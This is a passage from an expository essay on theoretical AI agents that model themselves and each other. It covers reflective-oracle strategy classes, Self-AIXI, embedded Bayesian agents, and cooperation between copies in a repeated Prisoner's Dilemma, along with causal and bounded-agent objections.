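| defect from round 1 | 12.0 | 12.0 |
| defect from round 2 | 12.8 | 12.8 |
| defect from round 3 | 11.9 | 13.5 |
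| never defect first | 11.1 | 20.0 |

If she gives the first possibility a probability above about 81 percent, she should defect from round 2, one round before Bob. Otherwise she should never defect first. Both plans are in the class. Her best plan is also in the class under any other beliefs about Bob's date, because both players defect forever after the first defection and she only has to choose when to start. The class is therefore closed, but it is tiny and covers only one game.

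Larger hypothesis classes are subject to a diagonal argument. In matching pennies, Ann wins a round if the pennies match, and Bob wins if they differ. Suppose both use deterministic strategies and each gives the other's strategy some positive probability. Each then learns to predict the other's penny and chooses accordingly, so both eventually win every round, which is impossible.

Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues explain in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) that adding the missing strategies one at a time doesn't help. If Bob's list of Ann's possible strategies lacks her best response, adding it changes his beliefs and therefore his own best response, which Ann's list may now lack. Adding that to her list changes her best response in turn. We also can't start with all strategies, because there are too many to give each a positive probability.

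### A class that contains its own best responses

Wyeth and colleagues solve the problem with the class of strategies that consult one shared reflective oracle. Ann's best response belongs to the class for the following reasons:

1. If the other players' strategies are in the class and a program can compute the rules of the game, Ann can use the oracle to approximate the probability of anything she might perceive.
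2. She can approximate the value of each action by planning far enough ahead, because later rewards count for less and less.
3. To compare two actions with values V and W between 0 and 1, she writes a program that returns 1 with probability ½(1 + V − W), and asks the oracle whether this is more than ½. For values of 0.7 and 0.4 the probability is 0.65, so the oracle answers yes and she takes the first action.
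4. If the values are equal, the probability is exactly ½ and the oracle may answer at random. Either action is then equally good.
5. This whole procedure is a program that consults the oracle, so it is one of the strategies in the class.

Step 3 is necessary because approximations can never confirm an exact tie. A program that waited until one action was clearly better might wait forever.

Ann also needs beliefs about which strategy Bob uses. Wyeth and colleagues construct a mixed strategy, ζ, that gives every strategy in the class positive weight and is itself in the class. With rough weights, such as those based on program length, ζ has to use its own forecasts to keep its probabilities consistent, so the construction uses Kleene's theorem to give the program its own text. If Ann expects Bob to play ζ, her best response is in the class. If Bob also expects ζ from Ann, his beliefs give that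 response positive probability.

Kalai and Lehrer's theorem then applies. If all players hold such beliefs and respond optimally, their behaviour in a known repeated game eventually stays as close as we like to an equilibrium in which nobody could gain more than a tiny amount by changing strategy. In matching pennies, both players eventually appear to toss fair coins, although the definition of a best response does not require them to randomise. The randomness comes from the oracle's answers when heads and tails have equal value. A rule such as "play heads if the values are equal" would lead back to the contradiction, but no strategy in the class has to follow it, because the oracle cannot report an exact tie.

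If the players also have to learn the rules of the game, best responses are not enough. A player may wrongly believe that any departure from its routine would be disastrous, and so never test the belief. Wyeth and colleagues use Thompson sampling, in which a player picks a hypothesis at random according to its current beliefs and acts for a while as if it were true. When players use these strategies in any game that a program can compute, the probability that a player's strategy is within a given small margin of the best response approaches 1. The strategies are limit-computable, but they still depend on all players having the same oracle, as the drivers on the narrow road did.

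### Self-AIXI

The players in this construction have beliefs about each other's strategies but don't need beliefs about their own. In 2023, Elliot Catt and colleagues introduced Self-AIXI, an agent that does use such beliefs. While AIXI plans every future action, Self-AIXI plans only the next one and predicts the rest with a self-model learned from its past actions. It chooses the action that would lead to the best result if it then behaved as predicted. As the self-model learns from these choices, it starts to predict good ones, so planning one step ahead comes to work like planning two steps, then three, and so on.

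This works only if Self-AIXI's own policy is among the candidate policies in its self-model. Catt and colleagues assumed this condition without proving it for a specific class of policies. Wyeth and colleagues, in the paper just described, and Meulemans and colleagues later used reflective oracles to construct a class that meets it.

An agent can include itself in its hypotheses and still choose poorly. Suppose every morning it can either take half a point or open a door to a full point, which it can then take or leave. If its self-model gives only a 30 percent chance that it would take the full point, opening the door seems worth 0.3 points, so it takes the half point. It would certainly take the full point if it got there, but it never opens the door, so it never gets evidence against its self-model. Planning two steps ahead solves this case, but for any fixed number of steps, a long enough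 row of doors can cause the same failure.

Meulemans and colleagues prove that, for any fixed planning depth, there is a computable environment and a choice of programming language for measuring simplicity with which the agent never converges to its best policy. The agent fails even though its hypotheses include the true world and itself. This refutes a conjecture by Catt and colleagues that only exotic hypothesis classes would cause such a failure. The agent does converge if it plans further and further ahead over time.

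### Universes instead of environments

Self-AIXI keeps its beliefs about itself separate from its beliefs about the world, so it learns nothing about its environment from observing its own actions. The embedded Bayesian agents of Meulemans and colleagues combine the two. Their hypotheses are "universes", each of which describes the agent and its environment together, and the agents update on both actions and percepts. To evaluate an action, the agent works out what it would expect to perceive if it learned that it had taken that action. This is joint AIXI's method applied to a hypothesis class that can include the agent.

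The method requires every universe mixture to leave a "grain of uncertainty" by giving every possible action a nonzero probability. An agent certain it would turn left could not work out what to expect if it turned right, because probabilities conditional on an event of probability zero are undefined.

A reflective oracle provides a suitable class of universes. Meulemans and colleagues also propose the reflective universal inductor, a predictor ρ that mixes the forecasts of many programs, giving simpler ones more weight. The programs can query whether the probability ρ assigns to the next bit being 1 (or 0), after a given history, is greater than p. The answers follow the same threshold rule as a reflective oracle's. So ρ averages over programs whose behaviour depends on ρ, and they prove that a consistent predictor of this kind exists.

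For programs that run forever, a reflective oracle divides the missing probability between the two outputs, but the inductor leaves it out, as Solomonoff's predictor does. The inductor has two disadvantages. All agents that use it must start with the same weights for their hypotheses, whereas agents that share a reflective oracle can start with different ones. Before printing each bit, a program must also set a limit on its questions without asking any. This rules out perfect planning over an unlimited future, which may need infinitely many answers. Agents that plan ever further ahead with ever smaller errors stay within the limit, and universes containing such agents belong to the inductor's class.

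### Playing against a copy

Updating on one's own actions matters most in a Prisoner's Dilemma against a copy of oneself. Suppose an agent plays many rounds with the payoffs above and cares only about the current round. It assigns probability c to its opponent being an exact copy of itself, and the remaining probability to its opponent being an unrelated program that cooperates with probability q.

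- If the agent cooperates, it expects 2 points from a copy and 2q from an unrelated program.
- If it defects, it expects 1 point from a copy and 1 + 2q from an unrelated program.

Cooperating is better by 1 point against a copy and worse by 1 point against an unrelated program, whatever q is. So the agent cooperates when c is more than ½.

It can reach that level without reading its opponent's code, whereas programs that cooperate by proof have to read it. If two copies meet and each starts with c = 0.1, both defect. A copy always makes the same move and an unrelated program might not, so every matching move is evidence that the opponent is a copy. The second column gives the prior probability that an unrelated program would have defected in every round so far.

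| Rounds played | Unrelated program would have matched | Probability of a copy | Next move |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.10 | defect |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.18 | defect |
| 2 | 0.30 | 0.27 | defect |
| 3 | 0.15 | 0.43 | defect |
| 4 | 0.10 | 0.53 | cooperate |

From round 5 on, both cooperate. If the opponent is really a program that always defects, the agent loses one point by cooperating in round 5. The opponent's defection in that round proves that it is not a copy, so the agent goes back to defecting. But if the agent gives programs that always defect such a high prior probability that the second column never falls below 1/9, two copies defect forever.

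Meulemans and colleagues argue that the starting value of c should be high, because a universe with two copies of one program takes about half as many bits to describe as a universe with two different programs of the same size. They also prove that Solomonoff's weights always link an agent's policy with its environment to some degree, though the link may be too weak for cooperation in a particular game.

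In a subjective embedded equilibrium, each agent acts optimally given its beliefs, and nothing that happens contradicts those beliefs. In repeated games with known payoffs, embedded agents whose hypotheses include the true universe get arbitrarily close to such an equilibrium. If the agents must also learn their rewards, the concept rules out very little, because any combination of deterministic policies is an equilibrium for some set of beliefs. An agent can believe that every other action would be catastrophic, and so never try one and learn otherwise.

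### The causal objection

A causal decision theorist would say that both copies should defect. The other copy's move does not depend causally on mine, so I should hold it fixed when I compare my options. Whatever the copy does, I score one point more by defecting. On this view, my cooperation would be evidence that the copy cooperates too, but that is no reason to cooperate, because my move doesn't cause the copy's, just as pressing the left button doesn't repair the machine.

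Meulemans and colleagues give two reasons for rejecting the causal rule. Evidential reasoning makes cooperation possible in ways that causal reasoning does not, and it fits current AI models, which estimate conditional probabilities and do not easily represent interventions. They also prove that, averaged over the agent's own prior, a predictor that accounts for similarities between agents does at least as well as one that ignores them.

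None of this answers the objection on its own terms. A causal decision theorist can agree that copies who cooperate score 2 each and copies who defect score 1, and still insist that each copy would have done better by defecting, given what the other did. Better predictions do not settle the disagreement, because both sides can accept the prediction that the copies will act alike. The appeal to current AI models is a reason to study evidential agents, whether or not they are rational. The case is stronger as a description of how agents with joint models of themselves and the world will behave than as an argument about how they should.

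The same behaviour can also come from a false causal belief. In another example, an agent considers only hypotheses about its environment and must learn its rewards. It gives some weight to the hypothesis that the environment copies its moves, and it ends up cooperating because it thinks its choice causes the other agent's. An observer who saw only the moves could not tell which kind of reasoning produced them.

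### Do bounded agents need any of this?

One may object that exact closure is the wrong target, because real agents have limited memory and time. A person can cooperate with a colleague for decades without a complete hypothesis about either of them. Game-playing programs of the MuZero family learn to predict the moves their own planning will produce, and they play well without a theorem about what their hypotheses include. The example of the doors strengthens the objection, because the agent in it satisfies the grain-of-truth condition exactly and still behaves badly.

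One reply is that the exact results show whether two good predictors can include each other among their hypotheses, which rough models cannot do. The matching pennies argument seemed to show that this was impossible. If two limited programs failed to predict each other, the cause might be their limits or a contradiction in mutual prediction itself. The oracle constructions show that there is no contradiction as long as strategies can randomise. Some of these strategies are also limit-computable, which gives real programs something to approximate.

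A second reply is that small errors can matter when someone else can find them. In matching pennies, if Ann gets one minute per move and Bob gets two, Bob can run her program to the end and choose the move that beats hers. The example shows that self-models can fail badly, but exact closure in the unbounded theory would not protect Ann. She loses because Bob has more computing time, and the theory removes such differences by giving every player the same oracle.

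The objection is therefore right about design. The theorems don't imply that a bounded agent should try to model itself exactly, and an engineer would do better to test the self-model in situations the agent normally avoids, as the example of the doors suggests. The theorems also don't imply that two copies of a current AI model will recognise each other and cooperate. The convergence results limit an agent's total prediction error, but they don't account for the computation behind each forecast. Oracles remove only one of the difficulties that Demski and Garrabrant describe. With an oracle, an agent can have a hypothesis about a world that contains it, but it still needs more computing power than any physical part of that world could have.

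Wyeth and Hutter regard this as the main limitation of AIXI with a reflective oracle, and say it is unclear how such an agent would treat self-improvement. An agent with unlimited computing power gains nothing from a faster successor, so the theory gives no guidance on the choice the greenhouse program faced.
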